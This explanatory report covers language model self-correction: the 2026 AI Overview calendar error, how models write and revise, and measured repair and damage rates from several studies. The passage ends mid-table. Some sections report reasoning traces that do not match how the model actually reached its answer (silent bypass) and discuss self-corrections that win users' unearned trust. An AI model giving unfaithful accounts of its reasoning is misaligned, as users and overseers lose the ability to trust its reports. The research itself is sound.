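# Self-correction in language model reasoning, and whether it hides systematic errors

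## What does it mean for a language model to correct itself?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It corrects itself when it replaces an answer or reasoning step it has already produced with one that is right. Researchers have used the term "self-correction" for several different things, which explains some of the disagreement about whether models can do it.

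A small example comes from January 2026, when people using Google Search noticed that its AI Overview, the machine-written summary above the search results, was wrong about whether 2027 was next year. Firstpost's *‘2026 is next year’* (2026) covered the mistake on 7 January. About a week later, Landymore's *Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* reported how several systems replied. The AI Overview answered no, gave the current year as 2026, and then listed 2028 as next year and 2027 as the year after that. The free version of ChatGPT 5.2 also began with no, then wrote "Wait — sorry, let me restate that clearly" and ended at yes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with no as well, then gave the correct date and said that next year would be 2027, and only then reversed its answer. Gemini 3, then Google's newest model, answered correctly at once.

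Claude's reply and the AI Overview both mention that the year was 2026, which refutes their own claims. Claude reversed its claim right after mentioning the year, while the AI Overview went on to give a calendar in which 2028 comes before 2027.

That contrast proves nothing about self-correction, because the systems use different models and software, and Landymore's article shows only a reply or two from each. Even the two Google products probably ran on different models. Google made Gemini 3 the default for AI Overviews on 27 January, according to 9to5Google's *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (2026). Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* explains that a router had until then sent it only the most difficult search questions. The case does illustrate the question of whether a correction that comes one sentence after a wrong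 answer fixes the fault or only hides it.

### How a model writes

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software around it picks one (often by a weighted random draw), and that token joins the text from which the model computes the next step. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025), a comparison of two kinds of text generator, gives the standard formula for the probability of a text. Written out for $N$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_N$, it is a product:

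$$\Pr(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \Pr(w_1) \cdot \Pr(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots \Pr(w_N \mid w_1, \dots, w_{N-1})$$

An autoregressive language model expresses the probability of a text as a product, in which each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The model generates tokens in order and never goes back to change an earlier one. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) calls this the main structural weakness of such models, because an early error stays in place and may spread through everything that follows.

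A language model cannot erase a token, but it can contradict it later. In the calendar case, after the model opened with "No", the context contained the question, the "No" and, a few words later, the date. All of these affect the next token. If together they make "wait" a likely continuation, the model can reverse its answer. The wrong answer stays in the text, and a reader who stops early will be misled by it.

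Some language models, however, can delete or replace text they have already generated. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) describes models that learn to remove unsafe passages by emitting a special marker, which deletes a chosen number of the preceding tokens. Diffusion language models start with a fully masked text and fill in many positions at once, over several passes. In principle, they can mask a doubtful word again and replace it. *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) points out that existing diffusion models could not revise what they had generated, and adds a confidence score to select which words to mask again.

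Many models now write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, as they work towards an answer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning models as those taught by reinforcement learning (training by reward) to produce long traces before answering. In these traces, models often write something like "wait" and change course. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) excludes reasoning models partly because they often take back an answer but also wander through alternatives to no purpose. This report uses "revision" for any change of answer or approach, including a change from right to wrong, so only some revisions are corrections.

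A single question can therefore yield more than one answer worth recording:

- The first answer is the first complete candidate that appears in a response or trace.
- The final answer is the one the model commits to at the end, and it is usually the only one that a test scores.
- The direct answer is what the model gives when researchers make it respond without a trace.

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, obtained direct answers by inserting a sentence that announced no further thinking, followed by the marker that closes the trace. They did this 64 times per question, with varied wordings, because direct answers vary too. One of their examples, from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, shows how far the answers can lie apart. On a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the direct guess was about 20. The first stretch of the trace reached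 the correct value, 211, and the model went on reflecting long afterwards. Here the first and final answers were right and the direct answer was badly wrong. A test that scored only the final answer would have recorded a success and nothing else. (Why wrong answers come first at all is a separate matter.)

### Kinds of correction

Researchers sort corrections by where the information comes from, by who asks for the correction, and by whether the text admits to it.

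Self-correction can be intrinsic or externally informed, depending on where the model gets its information. A model makes an intrinsic correction when it rereads its own sum and fixes it, and an externally informed one when it runs its program, sees an error message and fixes the code. The term "intrinsic self-correction" comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), which used it for correction without any external or human feedback. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, lists these external sources: code executors, proof assistants, search engines, human feedback, stronger models and reference answers.

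Some early experiments used the reference answers to decide when a model should try again. Telling a model to retry only when it is wrong gives it a strong hint, and on a yes-or-no question it reveals the correct answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) concludes more generally that gains from external feedback do not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. How often models do so without help varies considerably with the task.

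In prompted review, a model checks a finished answer after a separate request, as when a user types "are you sure?". In spontaneous revision, a model corrects itself within one response without being asked, as both chatbots did in the calendar case. A model that succeeds at one may not succeed at the other, because a request to check hints that something may be wrong, while a model revising spontaneously has to work from the text without that hint. Yang and Jia add that, in practice, users may never ask.

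A model can correct an error with or without saying so. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a model's reasoning, cut off everything after it and made the model continue from there. They sorted the continuations by what happened to the error. Suppose the altered step changed a 3 to a 7. In a stated correction, the model flags the problem, for example with "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". In a silent correction, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass, the model continues as if the step still said 3 and reaches the right answer without mentioning the error. Otherwise, the model uses the 7 and gets the answer wrong.

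Stated and silent corrections are hard to tell apart in practice. Jia and Mu used another language model to sort them, and the share classed as silent varied widely with the wording of its instructions, but the number of errors that carried through to a wrong answer did not change.

### Systematic errors and random slips

The software usually draws tokens at random, so the same question can get different answers. Repeating the question many times can therefore distinguish systematic errors from random ones. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question 20 times and is right twice, an accuracy of 10%. If the 18 wrong answers are all 42, that suggests something in the model favours 42, whereas 18 different wrong answers look like noise.

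Hägele and colleagues express the difference with an old statistical identity:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments and reported the fraction of error due to variance. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, took 20 samples per question and had a language model group them, separating answers that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the spread is the entropy $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions the model takes. With error measured by the Brier score (a squared-error score, one of three that Hägele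 and colleagues tried), the two invented patterns give the following results.

| Answers in 20 samples | Accuracy | Effective number of positions | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 18 times the same wrong number | 10% | 1.4 | 10% |
| 2 right, 18 different wrong numbers | 10% | 18.7 | 53% |

Both measures separate repeated errors from scattered ones, but the variance share does so less sharply than one might expect. Even when every wrong answer is different, the average answer is still far from the right one, and the formula counts that distance as bias. Graham and colleagues also object to this metric. They report cases where it gives counterintuitive results, and they find that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size on the same raw data. That dispute is about whether larger models become more erratic, and its outcome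 does not affect the distinction between repeated and scattered errors.

Their other warning matters more for interpreting experiments. Answers can vary without any slip, either because a question has several reasonable readings or because the model has no preference between the options. Consistency also doesn't establish correctness, since a model that gives the same answer 20 times has an effective number of positions of exactly 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

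A systematic error, in the full sense, is the same kind of error made repeatedly on a recognisable class of questions, so asking one question 20 times cannot establish one. Questions about the current year are a plausible candidate for such a class. In May 2025 Android Authority (2025) reported that Google's AI Overview insisted it was 2024, and in January 2026 Mint's *Google's AI overview says 2026 is next year. Elon Musk reacts* quoted an overview that gave the current year as 2025. Both answers were a year behind, but they are anecdotes, quite possibly from different models, and neither report gives an error rate from repeated trials.

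### Looking inside, and planting errors

Some researchers want to know what happens in a model before its answer appears, which counting answers doesn't show. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from these activations, such as whether the answer just given is wrong. Yang and Jia trained a probe on true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the models' own answers.

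A probe's accuracy can be misleading if its labels are flawed. Jia and Mu first labeled their three outcomes with a crude keyword rule, and their probe reached 99.9% accuracy. With better labels, the same kind of probe on the same activations reached 75.0%. The old labels had depended partly on which type of error the researchers had planted, and the probe had learned to detect that type.

An accurate probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests whether it does. Researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes. Yang and Jia subtracted the average activations after incorrect answers from the average after correct ones and called the difference $v$. They then replaced the activation $h$ at the end of a new answer with $h + \alpha v$ or $h - \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.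 If subtracting $v$ makes the model take answers back more often, the direction has some causal part in the behaviour.

In error injection, the researcher places a known error in the text and watches whether the model repairs it, ignores it or builds on it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a simple example. When the user's message claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, a model objected and gave 2, but when the same claim appeared in the model's own reply, it ended the reply without correcting it.

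An obvious objection to planted errors is that the model never made them. Jia and Mu concede that theirs are unnatural. Tsui defends planting errors because natural ones mix two explanations. A model may leave an error alone because it lacks the knowledge to spot it or because it fails to apply knowledge it has. Planting an identical error in both places holds the knowledge fixed, but the result needs a further check before anyone extends it to real errors.

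All these techniques require access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders, so researchers mostly study models that anyone can download. Yang and Jia worked mainly with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Jia and Mu used three models of 7 to 9 billion. These are far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots of 2026.

### How correction could hide an error

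To say that self-correction masks errors could mean any of three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

An error that a model corrects in one setting may return in another. For example, a model might first answer no, incorrectly, to the calendar question in 18 of 20 trials and reverse itself every time, so its final answers score 20 out of 20. If the same model runs inside a program that accepts only one word, yes or no, it has no room to correct itself, and its score could drop to 2. A masked error is one that a test misses because the model corrects it there, but that recurs when the correction is absent. An experiment can test whether real models behave this way by removing the room for correction and scoring the answers again.

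A right answer may also rest on faulty reasoning. In the silent case that Jia and Mu describe, the trace contains a 7 where the problem has a 3, but the answer is the one that follows from 3. Checking only the answer would not reveal the error, and the trace cannot be an accurate account of how the model reached the answer, because the written steps do not lead to it. How the model reached its answer can therefore stay hidden even if every answer is right.

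Self-correction may also lead users to trust errors that the model never caught. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay named after the rhetorical figure in which speakers correct themselves mid-speech, recalls that classical teachers had orators feign such corrections to seem more credible. A user who has seen a chatbot correct a mistake about the calendar may conclude that it checks its work, and then accept its next answer, about a medicine or a contract, with less care. The correction was genuine and the calendar answer is now right, so any harm would come from an uncorrected error in a different answer. Measuring that harm would require studying people as well as models.

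## How often do models turn wrong answers into right ones?

A model that goes back over its answers may fix wrong ones and spoil right ones, and a test score shows only the balance between the two. That balance depends on three quantities. Call the accuracy of the first answers $a$. The repair rate $c$ is the share of wrong first answers that the model turns into right ones, and the damage rate $d$ is the share of right first answers that it turns into wrong ones. The accuracy of the final answers is then

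$$a(1-d) + (1-a)c$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with $a = 0.80$, $c = 0.20$ and $d = 0.05$. It initially gets 80 right and 20 wrong, then changes 4 of the right answers to wrong ones and corrects 4 of the wrong answers. The final accuracy is $0.76 + 0.04 = 0.80$, the same as before, even though eight answers changed.

Revision raises the score only when repairs outnumber damage, so when $(1-a)c > ad$. This is the same as

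$$a < \frac{c}{c+d}$$

With the rates above, the limit is 0.80. At the same two rates, a model that starts at 30% would rise to 42.5%, and one that starts at 95% would drop to about 91%. These numbers are not a forecast, because real repair and damage rates change with the model and the questions. But the formula does show why a higher score is weak evidence that a model can find its own mistakes, since a model that gets most questions wrong has few right answers to lose by changing them.

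### When someone asks for a review

Early results on prompted review were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks when asked to check their answers without outside help. Huang and colleagues also objected to using reference answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

If the researcher stops the model whenever its answer is right, $d$ in the formula is zero. The final accuracy becomes $a + (1-a)c$, which can't fall below $a$ however badly the model judges its own work. Suppose a model gets half of a set of four-option questions right. If the researcher has it retry only the questions it got wrong, and it guesses at random among the three remaining options, it corrects a third of its errors and reaches 67% accuracy without having identified any errors itself.

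In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, a team at Bar-Ilan University tested newer models without reference answers and found that the results depended heavily on the task. In one task, SAT, the model must assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The team also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. It reported changed answers as a share of all questions. The repair and damage rates shown here for some of the models are instead shares of the wrong and right first answers, respectively.

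| Task | Model | First accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| SAT | DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | 92.7% |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 11% | 8% | 42.8% |
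| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% |
| HLE, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |
| HLE, multiple choice | DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% |
| HLE, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

On SAT, the models corrected most of their wrong answers and changed almost no right answers to wrong ones. This is hard to explain unless they were checking their answers, because a model that just tried again would also have gotten some of its right answers wrong.

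HLE is a different story. Claude Haiku 4.5 threw away about three quarters of its right answers and its score still went up, because 89% of its answers had been wrong to begin with. If the questions had five options each, blind guessing would earn 20%, well above where Haiku and DeepSeek V3.1 started. A second guess could therefore raise their scores without the model having noticed a single error. (Of the three HLE gains in the table, only DeepSeek V3.1's is statistically significant.)

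Within BBEH, review also seems to help more when answers are easier to check. The team had two language models rate each sub-task on how easily an answer could be verified and how much reasoning it needed. Gains from review correlated with both ratings, somewhat more strongly with verifiability (a rank correlation of 0.65) than with reasoning (0.54). On sub-tasks rated low on both, such as recommending films, review did little or made results worse. The correlations are only suggestive because the ratings are language models' opinions.

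A model may change its answer just because it was asked to review it, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the word game Codenames. A player in this game gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to review its clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced it in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. None of the other models did worse after review in this game.

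In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also found gains, some very large. They built a benchmark, CorrectBench, tested published correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets, and averaged the results over several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of these methods use web search or other tools, so only the methods without tools are relevant to intrinsic self-correction.

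In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer and rewrites it over several rounds. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average score rose from 18.6% with a plain prompt to 40.7% with Self-Refine. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it rose from 86.5% to 91.7%. Another method, Reflexion, was designed around outside tools, and when Tie and colleagues removed them, the GSM8K score dropped to 67.6%. Since the datasets were the same, how researchers ask for a review can decide whether it helps or hurts.

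Comparing against the plain prompt also favors Self-Refine. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning with no review scored 92.0%, slightly more than Self-Refine. But on MATH, a set of harder problems, Self-Refine did better, scoring 81.8% against 72.6% for step-by-step prompting.

The GPQA result needs more caution because the plain-prompt average was below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Many first replies may have contained no scorable answer. If so, a second pass that merely supplied one would look like a big correction.

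Differences in task, prompt and baseline explain much of the disagreement with Huang and colleagues. On many reasoning problems, a model can verify its answer only by solving the problem again, with the same weaknesses, but it can check a SAT answer quickly by a method that doesn't depend on how it found the answer. The later experiments also gave the model more computation when it reviewed its answers than when it did not. The Bar-Ilan team did not compare review with other uses of the same computation, such as generating several fresh answers and choosing the most common. Outside SAT, some of the gain may therefore come from a second attempt rather than from finding mistakes.

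Prompted review seems to add less for the strongest models in these tests. Gemini 3 Pro Preview started at 80.9% on the open-ended part of BBEH, repaired about 9% of its errors and gained 1.4 points. Tie and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model because its training drew on DeepSeek-R1's checking patterns, scored close to its baseline on most tasks. Stronger models' remaining errors may be harder to repair, or these models may already have revised their answers before the review prompt.

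### When nobody asks

Spontaneous revision is harder to count because the corrections sit inside a long reasoning trace. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, which had between 7 and 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to mark every line that gave a candidate answer, then compared each candidate with the next one in the same trace. The answer stayed the same in over 90% of these pairs, and usually changed from wrong to right in less than 2% of them.

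Those percentages make corrections look rarer than they are. Under the marking instructions, every restatement of an answer counted as a candidate, so a trace that corrects a mistake once and then repeats the right answer four times contributes one correction and four confirmations. DeepSeek-R1's traces on MATH-500, a set of 500 fairly easy problems, contained about six candidates each. Most traces also started with a right answer, so they had no initial mistake to correct.

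Comparing the first answer with the final one avoids the problem of restatements. On average over the five sets, final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than first answers, depending on the model. To see what this means for the errors, one can divide the gain by the share of first answers that were wrong. In terms of the formula, this gives

$$\frac{\text{final accuracy} - a}{1-a} = c - \frac{ad}{1-a}$$

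which is never more than the true repair rate $c$. Here are the figures for a small model and for the largest one that Kang and colleagues tested.

| Problem set | Qwen3-8B, first → final | Net share of errors repaired | DeepSeek-R1, first → final | Net share of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% → 82.1% | 2% | 89.6% → 90.0% | 4% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% |
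| AMC | 91.6% → 92.8% | 14% | 96.4% → 95.8% | below zero |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% → 80.3% | 28% | 78.4% → 82.6% | 19% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% |

Wrong first answers almost always stayed wrong on the AIME problems, but two thirds of those on MATH-500 seem to have become right. The average gain of a few points doesn't show this difference, because there were so few errors to correct on MATH-500.

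The MATH-500 figure is probably too high, though. People who checked a sample of the candidate answers marked by the language model accepted about 94%. If the remaining 6% include intermediate results wrongly marked as answers, each of those counts as a wrong first answer that was later "repaired". Only 5 to 8% of first answers on MATH-500 are wrong, so such errors could account for much of the apparent repair.

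Another experiment by Kang and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They trained a small model to detect when Qwen3-8B had produced its first candidate answer, then stopped the trace there and had Qwen3-8B give its final answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500 it fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Kang and colleagues present this mainly as a way to save computation, since the stopped traces were about 30% shorter. But it is also direct evidence that what the model writes after its first answer prevents a substantial share of the errors it would otherwise make, at least on easy problems.

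Models trained on long, reflective traces do much better, which is odd if later reflection adds so little on average. To investigate, Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on traces of different lengths. They built six training sets from traces that stated the right answer more than six times, cutting the traces off at the first candidate answer for one set, at the second for the next, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the longest traces covered about half as many problems as the set with the shortest.

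Training on Qwen3-8B traces cut at the sixth answer produced models that were 4.05 points more accurate than training on traces cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and revision after the first answer for 0.3. With DeepSeek-R1 traces, the gain was 3.8 points, of which revision contributed 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that seeing the same problem worked in several ways may teach a model to solve it properly the first time, but they did not test this explanation separately.

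Because traces that mostly repeat a right answer might not teach a model to repair a wrong one, Kang and colleagues made five more training sets, in which the share of traces containing a change from wrong to right ranged from none to all. After a wrong candidate, the chance that the next one was right stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no trend as that share increased. This result doesn't extend to methods that train self-correction directly. The researchers also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from later revision, and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 and 0.3.

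### Before the first complete answer

Kang and colleagues count corrections only after the first complete answer. By that point DeepSeek-R1 had written about 70% of its trace on average, and the count leaves out any mistake it had already corrected to reach a right first answer. The model may therefore correct many mistakes before its first answer even if it rarely corrects one afterward.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, looked at an earlier stage, the first reasoning step. They defined this step as everything in a trace before the first "Alternatively", a word models tend to write when they turn to a different approach. To check whether the step was right, they ended the trace there and recorded the model's answer. They generated 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems and compared those with right and wrong first steps, leaving out problems that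 the model always or never solved. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, final accuracy was about 40% lower after a wrong first step.

Part of that gap must come from differences in difficulty, because a hard problem makes both a bad start and a wrong final answer more likely. The gap remained when Liao and colleagues grouped the problems by difficulty, at 43% for the hardest group and 33% for the easiest, but problems within a group can still vary widely in difficulty.

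In their next experiment, they planted the error themselves. They took the concluding summary from a trace that had reached the right answer, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and put the rest at the start of a new trace as if it were the model's first step. In one version they left the numbers unchanged, and in the other they changed the right answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

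The 7-billion-parameter model corrected 28.5% of the planted errors, and Qwen3-8B corrected 37.0%. But Qwen3-8B also went from a correct start to a wrong final answer more often, in 28.6% of cases compared with 5.2% for the smaller model. The test is severe because the altered text is a tidy derivation in the model's own trace with only the result changed, and a real first attempt rarely looks so finished.

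Liao and colleagues also built a small benchmark, LaBoR, from 53 competition problems that each come with a faulty first step. They kept only first steps from which two smaller models had failed to recover, so the faults were not trivial. Most of the eight open-weight models they tested scored between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points lower with the faulty step than with the problem alone, a difference of two to six problems. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, solved 47.2% either way.

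Models that were better at solving problems did not always recover better from a faulty step. Two models derived from the same 32-billion-parameter parent scored much higher than it did on the problems alone, but the faulty step lowered their scores by 9.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the parent. Part of the difference arises because a stronger model has more right answers to lose.

### Changes of course

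d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, took on the popular idea that reasoning models have "Aha!" moments, in which they suddenly see that they are on the wrong track. They saved three small models at many points during reinforcement learning and collected over a million traces. The tasks were MATH-500 problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. GPT-4o then judged whether each trace contained a shift, which required both an explicit cue such as "wait" and a real change to the earlier idea.

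Only 6.31% of the traces contained a shift. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for traces without one.

That last comparison is misleading because about five sixths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which this model almost never solved, with or without a shift. On mathematics alone, traces with a shift were right 14.4% of the time, and traces without one 32.7%. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the difference shrank to about 8 points. On crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often (20.1% against 9.6%), but the advantage was no longer statistically significant among traces on the same clue.

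A model may write "wait" because the attempt is already going wrong, so the 8-point disadvantage doesn't show that changing course did harm. Comparing traces on the same problem doesn't remove this difference between attempts. To tell whether the shift helped, we would need to know how the same trace would have ended without it. The data do show that a visible change of course is not a sign of success in these models.

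Such moments were even rarer under a stricter definition. A problem counted as an "Aha!" moment only if the model had failed on it at every earlier stage of training, had rarely shifted on it before, and was now more accurate in traces with a shift than in its traces on that problem overall. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro allowed some slack in the first two conditions. On MATH-500, with the most random sampling setting, 0.57% of the pairs of problem and training stage qualified, and the average gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

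These models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the data came from the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which solved 35% of the MATH-500 problems after training. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o and again found few shifts and no consistent benefit, but the DeepSeek-R1 results are hard to rely on. Its shift rate on MATH-500 is at most 0.25% in the main text but about 5% in the detailed results in the appendix. Its accuracy was only about 54%, whereas Kang and colleagues measured 98.4% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 on the same benchmark. Strict answer matching or a tight length limit might explain such a gap, and a length limit would also cut off late corrections.

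d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then tried to bring about a change of course themselves. After a first pass, they ran the model again with an added sentence: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." This is a form of prompted review, and on MATH-500 it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 8.41 points. They report it as a success for prompting under high uncertainty, but the figure is an average over all the samples, uncertain or not. The published counts again allow one to work out the repair and damage rates, and for two larger models as well.

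| Model, on MATH-500 | First pass | Repair rate | Damage rate | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 23% | 23% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 34% | 17% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 22% | 37% | 40.0% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rate, and its accuracy rose only because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, a model that started at 80% accuracy would lose about 14 points. The second pass corrected 50,574 answers and spoiled 23,500. Repeating the first pass under the same conditions would on average produce equal numbers of each, so chance alone does not explain the improvement. But the model showed little ability to keep its right answers, and Llama 3.1 8B showed even less.

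Uncertainty helps predict where the prompt will work. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured it as the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over each trace. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely. In a follow-up with three different wordings of the prompt, a rise of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a right second answer by 2.2 to 2.5, after controlling for the problem and whether the first answer was right. Spontaneous shifts showed no such benefit. In the most uncertain fifth of the mathematics traces, those with a shift were still 7.4 points less accurate than the others, though with so few shifts this difference was not statistically significant.

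The strongest evidence for spontaneous revision comes from the text of reasoning traces. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models do well because their traces resemble a discussion among people who disagree. They gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1 and to DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, and used a language model to identify conversational behaviour in the traces. After adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1's traces were 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain a question followed by its answer, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a change in point of view. The difference was even larger between QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, and its ordinary counterpart. Conversational behaviour was also more common on harder problems.

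Models sometimes clearly correct themselves well before reaching an answer, as DeepSeek-R1 did on an organic chemistry problem when it wrote "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene". Kang and colleagues' method would miss a correction like this because there was no earlier complete answer to compare. The guidelines that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro gave human annotators might exclude it too, because they left out small fixes that don't change the overall method. DeepSeek-V3 worked through the same problem without any disagreement in its reasoning and reached a wrong answer.

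These counts do not give a repair rate, because a change in point of view does not necessarily correct anything. To test whether the conversational style has an effect, Kim and colleagues used steering to strengthen a pattern of activations associated with expressions of surprise or realisation in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. According to The Decoder's *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"*, accuracy on a mathematics task rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model checked its intermediate results more often.

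Their training experiments suggest the same. Models rewarded only for accuracy and correct formatting began to question themselves without being told to. The Decoder also reports that a 3-billion-parameter model first trained on dialogue-like traces reached about 38% accuracy after 40 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 28% for one first trained on monologues. Kang and colleagues also found that training on traces with more back-and-forth produced models that were better at reaching the right answer.

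The steering result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that revision is mostly cosmetic. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% with steering, so the model must have solved at least 38% of the problems it failed without it. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the model made the same mistakes and then repaired them, or avoided making them.

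## Why does the wrong answer come first?

When a model opens its reply with "yes" or "no", it commits to an answer before it has written any working. It computes that word in a single pass through its layers, the successive stages that turn the text so far into a prediction of the next token. If it works the problem out in writing first, it gets another pass for every token it writes. In the calendar case, the wrong "no" was the opening word.

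Dang and colleagues propose that a reasoning model makes a quick guess, which they call an "internal bias", as soon as it has processed the question. In their account, this guess continues to influence the model while it works through the problem, and the model is more likely to reconsider its worked-out answer if that answer disagrees with the guess.

When DeepSeek-R1 was asked how many r's are in "strawberry", for example, it spelled the word, counted three and wrote "But I thought strawberry has two Rs". It counted again several times and kept getting three, but at one point it wrote that it must be wrong because it remembered two. The model would probably have replied "two" if it had answered at once. Two never became its final answer, but it made the model doubt its correct count.

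### Measuring the guess

Since a model may never write its guess down, Dang and colleagues estimated it from the 64 direct answers they collected for each question. They then measured how far those answers lay from $a_{\text{final}}$, the answer that the same model reached by reasoning. For numerical questions the distance is the mean absolute error:

$$D = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} \left| a_i - a_{\text{final}} \right|$$

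Suppose the reasoned answer is 3 and, of 64 direct answers, 8 are 1, 40 are 2 and 16 are 3. Then $D = (8 \times 2 + 40 \times 1)/64 = 0.875$. For multiple-choice questions, the distance is the share of direct answers that differ from the reasoned one. $D$ compares the model's direct answers with its reasoned answer, not with the correct answer, so a model that makes the same mistake with and without reasoning has a distance of zero.

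Dang and colleagues tested three open-weight reasoning models on counting letters in words (with prompts in Chinese and in English), KnowLogic logic puzzles and AIME competition problems. In this table, direct accuracy is the accuracy of the most common of the 64 answers. The last column shows how much longer the traces were for the half of the questions with the larger $D$ than for the other half.

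| Task | Model | With reasoning | Direct | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, Chinese | DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 55.8% | 32% |
| Letter counting, Chinese | QwQ-32B | 92.6% | 36.8% | 21% |
| Letter counting, Chinese | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73.3% | 17.3% | 30% |
| KnowLogic | DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0% | 29.4% | 42% |
| KnowLogic | QwQ-32B | 51.6% | 29.7% | 26% |
| KnowLogic | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 27.2% | 24.9% | 21% |
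| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 76.7% | 3.3% | 24% |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B | 73.3% | 0% | 32% |
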